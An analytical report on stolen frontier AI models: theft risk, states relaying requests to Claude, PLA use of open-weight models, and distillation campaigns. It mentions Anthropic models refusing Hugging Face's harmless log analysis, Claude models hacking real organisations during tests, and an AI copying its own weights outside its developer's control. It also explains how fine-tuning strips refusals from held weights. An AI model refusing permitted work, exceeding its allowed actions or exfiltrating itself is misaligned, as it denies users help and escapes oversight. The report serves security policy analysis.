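# Military and intelligence exploitation of stolen frontier AI models

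## What a stolen model is, and what is known about theft so far

A frontier AI model is a model at or near the highest general capability of its time. The companies that build the strongest models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, mostly keep them on their own servers and sell access. A state that stole one could copy it onto its own computers, run it in secret, adapt it, and use it for hacking, intelligence analysis, weapons research or propaganda.

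How much such a theft would matter depends on what a state could do with a stolen frontier model that it could not do with the models already available to it. Any government can download good models for free, and China's can also call on companies that build their own. If these models do a job about as well as the stolen one, the theft adds little to that job, however much the stolen model cost to make. But the theft adds a great deal if the stolen model can break into networks that none of the state's other models can.

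### Weights, and the ways of using them

A model's weights are the numbers its developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. They hold what the model has learned, and for a large model they fill terabytes of storage. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, treated them as the part most worth guarding, because they are the product of everything the developer spent on data, research and computing power. It cited estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

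A thief does not have to pay to train the model. Besides the weights, the thief needs only the model's architecture (the layout of the network that the weights fit into) and inference compute (the chips and power that run a trained model). RAND put the cost of inference in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or pieces of words, which works out to under seven dollars for a million words. But agents, which are models set up to carry out many steps by themselves with tools such as a command line, process far more text than chatbots do. A state short of chips could therefore have a stolen model and still be unable to run many copies of it.

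Most people use frontier models through hosted access. Questions typed into ChatGPT go to OpenAI's servers, and applications connected to Claude send requests to servers run by Anthropic or a partner. The developer can log those requests, refuse them and close the account. In 2025 Anthropic found hackers using Claude against other organisations. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the targets (Fortune, 2025). Self-hosting removes these controls. A ministry that runs a model on its own machines can give it secret documents, and no outsider can see the questions or switch the model off.

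States can run some AI models on their own hardware without stealing them, because developers have published the weights, as DeepSeek did with R1 and Meta did with Llama 4. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, stressed that publication is irreversible, because a developer can take down its own copy but cannot recall everyone else's.

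Safeguards are the training, filters and account monitoring a developer uses to try to prevent harmful use. They sometimes block harmless use too. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, suffered an intrusion and asked two of Anthropic's models to analyse the attack logs. After getting refusals, it turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model (James, 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*). Filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't restrict someone who holds the weights. The effects of the training are in the weights themselves, but Bengio and colleagues concluded that a user who holds the weights can undo that training much more easily than a customer can.

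One way to undo it is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning ordinarily has harmless uses, such as adapting a model to legal drafting or to a language with few speakers. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the customer must then send its data to the developer, which an intelligence agency would be unlikely to accept for its own files.

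Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. A company might ask Claude a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which would copy some of Claude's ability without taking its weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American security agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this to American models on a large scale.

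### The public record of theft

Bengio and colleagues found that nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. They noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

Weights had leaked before then. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently: a Meta language model in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both spread online, where anyone could find them, so no state gained something its rivals lacked. Meta itself went on to publish the weights of later Llama models.

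The lack of a confirmed theft is limited evidence that none has happened. A thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced state hackers had never become public, and RAND added that most long-running intrusions of this type go undiscovered for years. The record supports the narrower claim that no one has publicly shown a state using a stolen frontier model.

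None of the incidents that have come to light in 2026 is known to have involved the theft of model weights. In April Anthropic was investigating a report that a small group had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, through an outside contractor. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group used the model regularly but not for hacking. The group had unauthorized access to a hosted model, so its members could put questions to it, but Anthropic could in principle cut them off.

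In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in a company conference room. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). The criminal complaint did not describe what the engineer might have wanted to do with any recordings.

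Later that month a security start-up called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours. It was working under a programme through which Anthropic lets outsiders test its defences. Anthropic confirmed limited access but denied that Cathedral had reached weights, source code or customers' conversations (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Anthropic also said the same researchers had earlier spent several days failing to break into its software directly (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). The two sides still dispute how serious the intrusion was. Cathedral's agents did reach internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models, which a foreign intelligence service would want to read even without the models.

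### Who might steal weights

RAND's 2024 study is still the usual starting point for thinking about who might steal a model. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted possible attackers into five classes of "operational capacity". Each class has all the abilities of those below it.

| Class | Type of operation | Who typically runs it |
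|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and better hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | Skilled individuals, and capable groups on low-priority work |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, which can mount over 100 such operations a year |
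| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, for a handful of targets |

The scheme ranks operations, so the same state can appear in two rows. An agency that runs OC4 operations every week will save an OC5 operation for something it badly wants. Whether it would use one to steal a set of weights depends on how much better that model is than the models it can already run.

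RAND matched each class with a security level and listed the measures a developer would need to reach it. In mid-2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach the fifth level, which would protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states, and that some of the necessary measures might take five years to develop. Its experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed widely about states. Some thought the third level would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's feasibility scores for the top classes average these opinions, so they are better read as informed guesses than as measurements.

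*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2024 study, drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society. It ranked defensive measures instead of attackers and did not replace the 2024 study's five attacker classes. The participants ranked a national strategy for deterring theft or sabotage by other states as most important. They ranked tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights, which RAND had already called for in 2024, eighth. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclosed that the recommendations could enlarge its market.

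### What rented, downloaded and distilled models can show

There is no public case of a stolen frontier model in use, so the evidence has to come instead from models that states have rented, downloaded or copied by distillation.

Rented models come closest to stolen ones in ability. State hackers who open an account with Anthropic or OpenAI use a model at or near the frontier against real targets, and the developer's logs record their requests. But they face limits that a thief would escape. Safeguards interfere with some requests, developers close accounts in the middle of operations, and agencies have good reason to keep secret files out of conversations that an American company may be reading. A rented model is therefore probably less useful to a state than the same model would be on the state's own machines. The public also learns of these cases only when a developer notices them, so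 the most careful users are missing.

An army that downloads an open-weight model can run it on a closed network, fine-tune it on its own documents, strip out the safeguards and keep it indefinitely, just as it could with stolen weights. How armies use these models is therefore good evidence of what states want a private model for, but weak evidence of what a stronger model would add. A stolen model may also have fewer built-in protections. A developer that plans to publish its weights can prepare for misuse, for instance by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. The developer of a closed model may not have done so because it was relying on filters and monitoring while the model was in use. Bengio and colleagues warned that a stolen model might have none of the protections of a published one.

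Distilled models show how much of a frontier model's ability a rival can acquire from the model's answers alone, but not what the answers failed to transfer. Each successful distillation also improves the models a state can run without stealing, which makes the original less worth stealing.

Laboratory comparisons provide some of the evidence that the stand-ins leave out. Testers can give a closed frontier model and the best downloadable one the same tasks and measure the gap in their results. This isolates the models' ability well, but it is a poorer guide to what an agency would achieve with its own staff, targets and existing tools.

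All of this evidence bears on uplift, which is how much more an actor achieves with a given model than with the best tool it would otherwise use. For a theft, the baseline is the domestic alternative, the best model the state could run itself without stealing, including models published abroad. If a stolen model found serious flaws in 12 of 20 programs and the domestic alternative found them in 9, the uplift would be three programs, though a report on the stolen model alone would give the figure as 12. A state that steals a model it could have rented mostly gains secrecy, freedom from refusals and the certainty that nobody can cut off its access.

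Bengio and colleagues describe the same reasoning for open-weight releases under the name "marginal risk", and they note two difficulties that also apply to theft. The added risk is hard to estimate because it depends on who uses the model and for what, and a series of small increases, each tolerable on its own, can add up to a large one. The baseline also changes as open-weight models improve. Early in 2026 the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests, so any uplift a stolen model gives over downloadable ones may be gone a year later.

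Much of the published evidence comes from a single company, Anthropic, which has an interest in how people read it. Anthropic sells hosted models, and reports that it detected attackers and shut them out help to advertise hosting. It has also argued for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, and accounts of Chinese hackers using its models strengthen that case. Its November 2025 disclosure that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool against roughly 30 organisations rested on logs that only Anthropic holds. But the company has also published information that reflects badly on it. In July 2026, as Chowdhary noted, it disclosed that Claude models had hacked real organisations in three incidents during its own tests. Its reports of what particular accounts did are probably sound. Its estimates of how much of the work Claude did, and how much the hackers could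 have done without it, need more caution because outsiders cannot check them against the logs.

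## Kimi and DeepSeek requests passed to Claude: why agencies want their own copy

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) reports that in 2026 two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' work. Some of these customers seem to have been working for the Chinese military, the Chinese police and a Russian defence body, and their files ended up on an American company's servers. This is a good reason for an agency to run a model on its own machines, but a much weaker reason to steal one.

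### What Anthropic saw

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, used a proxy service that opens accounts under false identities and passes requests through them. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, about what a light user might send. The vast majority went to Opus, a line of Anthropic's larger models. Moonshot also saved some of the exchanges to train its own models.

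DeepSeek was more selective. It tagged people using its models through coding tools such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and relayed requests from some of them to Opus. Anthropic gave no separate count of these requests; its figure of over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July covers everything it classed as distillation by DeepSeek.

One Kimi user, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (China's military), uploaded data about one person from a camera archive and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The data came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military facilities and outside institutes affiliated with China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence electronics company. DeepSeek passed Anthropic requests from an IT operator working with the data of an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence.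 The requests contained working login credentials for a Russian government database. Engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police also used DeepSeek. One of their tools took a citizen's national ID number and compared the person's movements with police records.

Other forwarded requests came from industry. An engineer at a large state-owned enterprise gave Kimi internal code and working credentials from several major Chinese companies, and an employee of a technology company gave DeepSeek the full specifications of a flagship AI programme.

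Neither company has given a substantive public answer. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not reply to a request Bloomberg sent outside office hours, according to the Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called American accusations of distillation baseless in fact and in law. But the ministry was responding to accusations that American security agencies had made two days before Anthropic's report, and it did not address the forwarding of requests to Claude.

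The evidence for the forwarding comes from Anthropic's own monitoring. TMTPost's *Anthropic之恶*, a hostile Chinese commentary, fairly objected that no independent party had checked the figures. Anthropic also admitted it did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers about the forwarding.

The Chinese government seems to have taken the claim seriously, though. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that China's internet regulator was investigating both companies, citing people with knowledge of the matter. Officials visited their offices and questioned executives and staff to judge how serious the leak was, according to *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), a summary of the Western reporting by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The government was reportedly worried that military, police and company data had reached the Americans.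 *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the investigation did not focus on Alibaba, which Anthropic had accused of copying Claude on a much larger scale. The regulator apparently cared more about the data Chinese companies had sent abroad than about their copying of Claude.

### What an agency gives up by renting

A model's provider learns more about its users than a search company does. A search company gets a few keywords, whereas the Chengdu user submitted the records themselves and a question that revealed what the user's office wanted to know. Some users try to withhold details. Scientists on one state research programme used Claude to help write their quarterly progress reports, but concealed the names of the toxin and viral proteins they were studying and told Claude to keep the descriptions vague. Anthropic could still tell that one of the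 proteins came from a virus on the World Health Organization's priority list. Withholding the names also limits how much a model can help, because it cannot use information about the specific proteins.

Providers can agree not to store a customer's exchanges, an option Anthropic offers to some business customers. Anthropic listed abuse of this arrangement among the ways state-linked researchers avoided detection. An agency that relied on such an agreement would still have to trust an American company to delete its exchanges.

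Anthropic does not serve China, Russia or Iran, so users there usually reach Claude through a proxy service. Proxy operators often save their customers' conversations, and some sell them. Anthropic found that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, had bought such transcripts from data vendors for training. A ministry that uses a proxy may therefore be exposing its work to the proxy's operator and whoever buys the logs, as well as to Anthropic.

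Hosted models also refuse some requests. When the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's strongest model on general sale, the safeguards hindered it so much that it switched to an older Claude model and a model from another American company. Refusals are patchy, however. In biology, Anthropic's filters blocked the work they were designed to block but let through other research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Part of the problem for an agency is that it cannot know in advance which requests will fail.

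A ban does not always achieve much. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A system that needs the model every day is more vulnerable to a ban. Anthropic also banned a consultant in Mali who had used Claude to build a platform for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards, and whom it judged to be working with the state intelligence service. The finished platform kept working because it used local models on the operator's own premises, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. This arrangement suits a state without a strong model of its own. It can rent the best model to build a system, when losing access is an inconvenience, and then run the system on a model that nobody else can switch off.

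The provider also decides what it serves. To hinder copying, Anthropic has started summarising Claude's reasoning before customers see it, and it tightened its filters when it launched Fable 5. Such changes also affect customers who had no part in the copying. Moonshot's customers got a different company's model. A police department that had measured how often Kimi misread its records would have been measuring some mixture of Kimi and Claude, with no way to tell them apart.

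The provider can also disclose what it sees. Anthropic shared intelligence from its cases with authorities "where appropriate" and then published the cases. It wrote that early knowledge of sensitive state research gives governments a chance to respond with policy or, in extreme cases, law enforcement. American companies have similar worries. According to TMTPost, media reports say that Nvidia and two defence contractors, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton, have limited internal use of Anthropic's models for fear that employees would feed them sensitive information.

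### What an agency gains by holding the weights

Many classified networks have no internet connection, so a request typed on one cannot reach Anthropic, but model weights can be carried in on a disk. A developer may agree to install a model inside such a network for a friendly government, but the Chinese and Russian governments cannot expect that from Anthropic.

Once the model is inside, the agency can fine-tune it on its own files. Suppose analysts have spent ten years marking intercepted messages as important or not. Engineers can train the model on those messages and marks until its judgements come close to the analysts', including on code names and slang that never appeared on the public internet. The new weights will carry traces of the secret material, so the agency has to guard them as carefully as the files. Fine-tuning a very large model also takes more computing power than running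 it, and it requires people who know how to do it. For many jobs it's easier to leave the weights alone and put the relevant documents into the prompt, though even that requires a machine that can hold secrets.

The agency can also train away refusals. The result, sometimes called a "helpful-only" model, tries to do whatever the user asks. Removing refusals adds no knowledge, so a model that never learned a subject will still be bad at it.

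Finally, an agency's own copy stays the same version. The agency can test it once, write procedures around its known faults and use it for years, and no company can retire it. But the copy also becomes outdated. Anthropic described misuse of four successive versions of Opus, from 4.6 to 5, in activity it disrupted over about nine months. A thief who had taken the first would have been three versions behind by the end.

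### Why secrecy alone is no reason to steal

An agency can get all of these benefits from a published model. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026. If the Chengdu user's office had run a downloaded Kimi on its own machines, Moonshot could not have forwarded its requests. The table compares the three options for a state such as China.

| | Renting a frontier model | Running a published model | Running a stolen frontier model |
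|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | The best on sale | Some months behind the best | The best at the time of the theft, then ageing |
| Outsiders who can read requests | The developer and any middleman | None | None |
| Refusals | The developer decides | The agency can train them away | The agency can train them away |
| Loss of access | Possible at any time | Impossible once downloaded | Impossible once copied |
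| Newer versions | Arrive as the developer releases them | Free when a developer publishes them | Need another theft |
| Chips | The developer's | The agency's | The agency's |

The last two columns differ only in ability and in how an agency gets newer versions, and the published model is better on newer versions. The case for theft therefore rests on ability. But an agency can often rent that ability from a foreign company, unless the work is too secret to share. Theft adds most on tasks that are both too sensitive to send out and too hard for the domestic alternative. Summarising foreign newspapers is not that sensitive, and the domestic alternative can probably handle much routine police work.

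It is hard to say whether the forwarded requests meet the second condition. They are good evidence of a leak but almost no evidence of uplift. The users had chosen Kimi and DeepSeek, so they presumably thought those models were good enough. But Claude answered the requests, and Anthropic did not report how good the answers were or how the Chinese models would have done on the same questions. 林 noted that anyone who judged Kimi by those answers was partly judging Claude. Moonshot may have forwarded requests because Claude's answers were better, or equally because it wanted training data.

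Some state bodies keep using outside services because large models need so much hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each they fill 2.8 terabytes, so it takes about ten chips with 288 gigabytes of memory apiece just to hold one copy. A large ministry can manage that, but a city police department may prefer to pay a Chinese company for access, and it then has to trust that company with its secrets. A stolen copy of Claude in Beijing would not have protected the officer in Chengdu unless Beijing had also given that officer access to it.

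Renting from an American company also has advantages. The customer gets new models as they come out, needs no chips, and leaves the engineering to the developer. State institutions evidently think this is worth the exposure. Anthropic recently reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it called adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts using Claude, although it does not offer Claude in some countries and bans accounts that evade the restriction. One customer of a proxy service used Claude to write an entire grant application for a state-associated laboratory in about an hour, on an account shared by more than a dozen unrelated customers.

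Most of the 35 efforts were ordinary civilian science, where exposure does little harm, and only some could have had military uses. Anthropic cannot see institutions that run their own models, so the sweep did not cover them. The sweep is reasonable evidence that state bodies will accept exposure for much of their work, but it does not show that their most secret work is also on Claude.

### Other motives for theft

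A thief might want a model for more than spying and weapons work. Banerjee considered a wider list of uses in the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which Banerjee called hastily written, and was sceptical about much of the list.

Selling the public access to a stolen model would probably be a bad business. Banerjee argued that a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices because it lacks enough chips and the economies of scale that come with millions of customers. A thief might do better with a model that its developer had not yet released, but the developer could respond by releasing it. A company that only wants a better product can also distil a rival's model without breaking in. 林 reported that Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Bloomberg that unauthorised distillation shortens competitors' development and may let them charge less.

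A thief could instead sell the weights to another government. Banerjee guessed that some might pay $100 million or more, then doubted the figure because a buyer that can download a model only a couple of months behind the frontier has little reason to pay so much. Another possible motive is to learn how the developer trained the model, but Banerjee expected the weights alone to reveal little beyond the architecture unless the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents. A reader replied that even then, prompting the model might not reveal the secrets.

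Banerjee put more weight on stealing a model before its public release. If a company had an internal model that made its AI research, say, five times faster, a country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor and perhaps overtake the company. This motive is more convincing than the others because a state cannot rent an unreleased model. The copying campaigns that Anthropic described all targeted publicly available models, and it saw no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public cannot use. Nobody can send a model millions of questions through false accounts if it has no public accounts. A state that wants such a model may have to steal it, find an insider with access, or wait.

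People who believe that all models should be open might steal one to publish it. Banerjee thought governments unlikely to do this, because it would reveal the theft and damage diplomatic relations. A developer can train a hidden response to a secret phrase into its model, then type the phrase into any suspicious service to check whether it uses that model. Banerjee's list of possible thieves also includes an AI system that copies its own weights to computers its developer does not control.

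Banerjee suggested that a state might get only one good chance to steal a model, because AI companies would tighten their security after discovering a theft, but added that there might be many, because security is hard. If there is only one, a state has reason to wait for a model it can neither rent nor match.

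## Llama, DeepSeek and distilled models in Chinese military research

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. They came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They meant ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and to give commanders reliable information, according to a November Reuters report carried by The Japan Times (2024).

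The team fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion weights on 100,000 military dialogues. The team did not say exactly how the PLA would use it, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. Meta's terms forbid military use of Llama, but RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, pointed out that such terms are hard to enforce once a model is released.

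ChatBIT is weak evidence that the PLA needed a stolen model. A stolen GPT-4 would have been far more capable, but the researchers didn't even use the larger, stronger Llama models that Meta had already published for free. They probably chose a small model because it is cheaper to train and run. At one byte each, ChatBIT's 13 billion weights take up 13 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card.

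### What the PLA wanted in 2023 and 2024

*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a wider survey for the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, also covers the ChatBIT paper. It draws on PLA newspaper articles, academic papers, patents, procurement records and contractors' publicity, mostly from 2023 onward. Haver did not check whether the tools worked, and warned that people who build or sell them have reason to exaggerate.

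The most ambitious design came from a research institute of Norinco, a state-owned weapons maker. In October 2024 it applied for a patent on a way to fine-tune ChatGLM, an open-weight Chinese model, with five kinds of intelligence: public sources, human agents, intercepted signals, maps and imagery, and technical data on weapons. Military specialists would check and supplement the training examples. A separate database of current intelligence would supply facts for the model's prompts, so it would not have to rely on what it had learned in training. The institute hoped the model would help with every stage of intelligence work, from planning collection to evaluating finished reports.

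PLA institutes applied for patents on narrower tools. One tool would write Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. Another would process satellite imagery using a Llama model about half the size of the one behind ChatBIT. The Academy's War Research Institute described using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to help build datasets of political and economic events.

Purchases were harder to find. Among hundreds of likely references to generative AI in the procurement records, Haver identified three probable purchases or attempted purchases for intelligence work and 15 more that were too vague to confirm. One of the three was a shipbuilding institute's request for tools that worked with an "OpenAI interface". Haver concluded that the institute probably wanted OpenAI's technology, which is possible, but many other companies' models also accept requests in OpenAI's format.

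In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) worked from a much larger set of documents, more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find these requests, had a language model translate them, and read a large subset themselves. They saw no classified requests. They gave no counts by task because many requests were too vague to classify or covered several tasks.

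The PLA wanted software that could predict unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. It also wanted help allocating resources and setting military objectives, partly, the CSET researchers thought, because it doubts its own officers' judgement. Many requests were aimed at American strengths at sea and in space, including algorithms to pick out submarines in sonar recordings, follow ships by combining several sensors, or work out a satellite's orbit. Others were for face recognition that worked on people wearing masks, deepfake systems, and translation from Ukrainian.

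A stolen frontier model would have been the wrong tool for many of the requests on this list. Finding a submarine, for example, takes a specialised model and many sonar recordings. Claude could help engineers write the software, but it would not supply the recordings. A frontier model would have suited the requests for translation, forecasting and summaries of foreign research much better. One such request was for a language model to gather material from across the internet on people the PLA might want to influence.

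Most of the requests had relatively small budgets, and many gave the supplier only three to six months. The CSET researchers took this as a sign of experimentation and prototyping. They had no evidence on whether the resulting products worked or whether the PLA adopted them.

### DeepSeek from 2025

DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 a month later. By late May 2025, Haver had found over 150 references to DeepSeek in military and defence-industry procurement records, though some came from the same documents. ChatGLM and Alibaba's Qwen appeared far less often.

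*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that explicitly called for tools built on DeepSeek. The PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, so these were a tiny share of the total. Cheung and Lau still thought the focus on one company was significant, and reported that some pilot projects had begun.

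Some of the requests were for offensive work. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a practice network for cyber operations that would use DeepSeek and other large models, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The PLA unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has also worked with a Chinese firm on a DeepSeek-based system, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS.

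Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records in 2025 and found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated use of DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen. Norinco had shown the P60, a vehicle running on DeepSeek that can perform combat-support work autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour. Beihang University was using DeepSeek to improve drone swarms' decision-making against small, slow aircraft. How such systems work and how widely the PLA has deployed them are state secrets, and Reuters could not establish whether all the products existed.

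Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they estimated would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. At more than 200 scenarios a second, the language model can hardly have reasoned at length about each one. Ordinary simulation software probably did most of the assessment, and a stronger language model would not have improved that part much.

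The best evidence that the Chinese military has received such models comes from TRS, a Chinese data company. According to Haver's summary, the company's 2024 annual report listed the PLA's National Defense University and National University of Defense Technology among the customers for an intelligence model built on DeepSeek. The model searches public sources, answers questions and compiles reports.

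For these buyers, DeepSeek was the domestic alternative, free, able to run on a closed network, and not dependent on the goodwill of an American company. Reuters linked its popularity to what Beijing calls "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less reliance on Western technology. A stolen American model would fit poorly with that policy, even if it were more capable.

### Small models trained on American answers

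Some military-linked researchers still wanted American models and used distillation to obtain part of their capabilities. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviews dozens of Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026. In a typical project, researchers send a batch of questions to a hosted model, save the answers and train a small model on them, which they then run on their own machines. The American company may see the questions, but it never sees the files the finished model processes.

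Members of a PLA unit, which Cheung thought might belong to the Rocket Force, used GPT-3.5 to train small models that summarise what computer code does. They found no significant differences in accuracy, completeness or concision between the small models' summaries and GPT-3.5's. A stolen copy of GPT-3.5 would have cost more to run and been hardly any better at this task.

In another project, researchers at Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police collected eight answers to each question from InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, and corrected the weaker ones by hand. They reported that this greatly improved their own model's performance. At the North University of China, which grew out of the arms industry, researchers distilled Claude into a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, and proposed using it for social media monitoring and content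 moderation. Cheung's endnotes are partly out of order, but the matching reference seems to be a paper on classifying text with limited hardware, which would explain why the researchers wanted a small model.

Of the police and surveillance projects Cheung found, most distilled Chinese models instead. For example, engineers at a state-owned electronics group shrank large security models enough to run inside street cameras.

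Cheung estimated that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish such work, so the papers describe experiments on American models from 2023 and 2024. Secret projects may be more advanced. The table shows how far the main projects had progressed.

| Project | Model behind it | Task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | Llama | Military intelligence and advice | Research model; no known use by troops |
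| Norinco institute's intelligence model | ChatGLM | All stages of intelligence work | Patent, May 2025 |
| TRS's intelligence model | DeepSeek | Searching public sources, writing reports | Company reports military customers |
| P60 vehicle | DeepSeek | Combat support | On show since February 2025; deployment unknown |
| Cyber practice network | DeepSeek and others | Training for cyber operations | Tender |
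| Code summariser | Small models distilled from GPT-3.5 | Describing software | Working research model |
| Text classifier | Small model distilled from Claude | Monitoring social media | Research model; monitoring only a proposal |
| Street-camera model | Small model distilled from larger security models | Recognising faces in poor light | Research model; extent of use unknown |

### The distillation campaigns

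The military projects were much smaller than the distillation Anthropic attributed to Chinese AI companies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June it accused Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). In September it attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July. The daily average rose from about 640,000 in the first Alibaba count to 1.6 million in the second, so either Alibaba sped up or Anthropic had learned to recognise more of its traffic.

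At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Anthropic also attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot from May to July, over 3.4 million to Zhipu across 17 days, and over 400,000 to Xiaomi across 20 days. These figures measure traffic and don't show how much the companies' models learned from it. For example, Zhipu had over 3 million exchanges with Claude in one ten-day period and used most of them to clean up answers it had already collected.

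Anthropic reported that Alibaba used the Claude transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models, so any PLA unit can download those models and use whatever they learned from Claude without contacting an American company.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens since 2024 from versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which is Zhipu's name abroad. The agencies also challenged DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure because it left out the cost of data acquired by distillation. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely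 with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that this accuses Beijing of knowing about the campaigns, not of directing them.

Some supporting evidence comes from a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which tested several Chinese models for signs of distillation. Cheung reported that Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 identified itself as an OpenAI product. These answers suggest distillation, but a model can also learn them from chatbot transcripts on the public web.

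Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. A scholar at Xiangtan University had already made a more detailed case, according to Cheung's summary. The scholar argued that American companies' clauses against distillation are practically unenforceable, because copyright protects how something is expressed and not what it does, and distillation takes what a model does. The scholar proposed that Beijing let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a set fee, with or without the foreign companies' consent.

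### What distillation transfers and what it leaves behind

CNAS described four ways to use a stronger model's answers in training a weaker one. The stronger model can write practice problems and examples, produce step-by-step reasoning for the weaker model to imitate, and remove errors and duplicates from the training data. It can also grade the weaker model's repeated attempts at a hard task, and training then reinforces whatever worked. This last method goes beyond imitation because the weaker model can learn solutions that the stronger one never wrote down.

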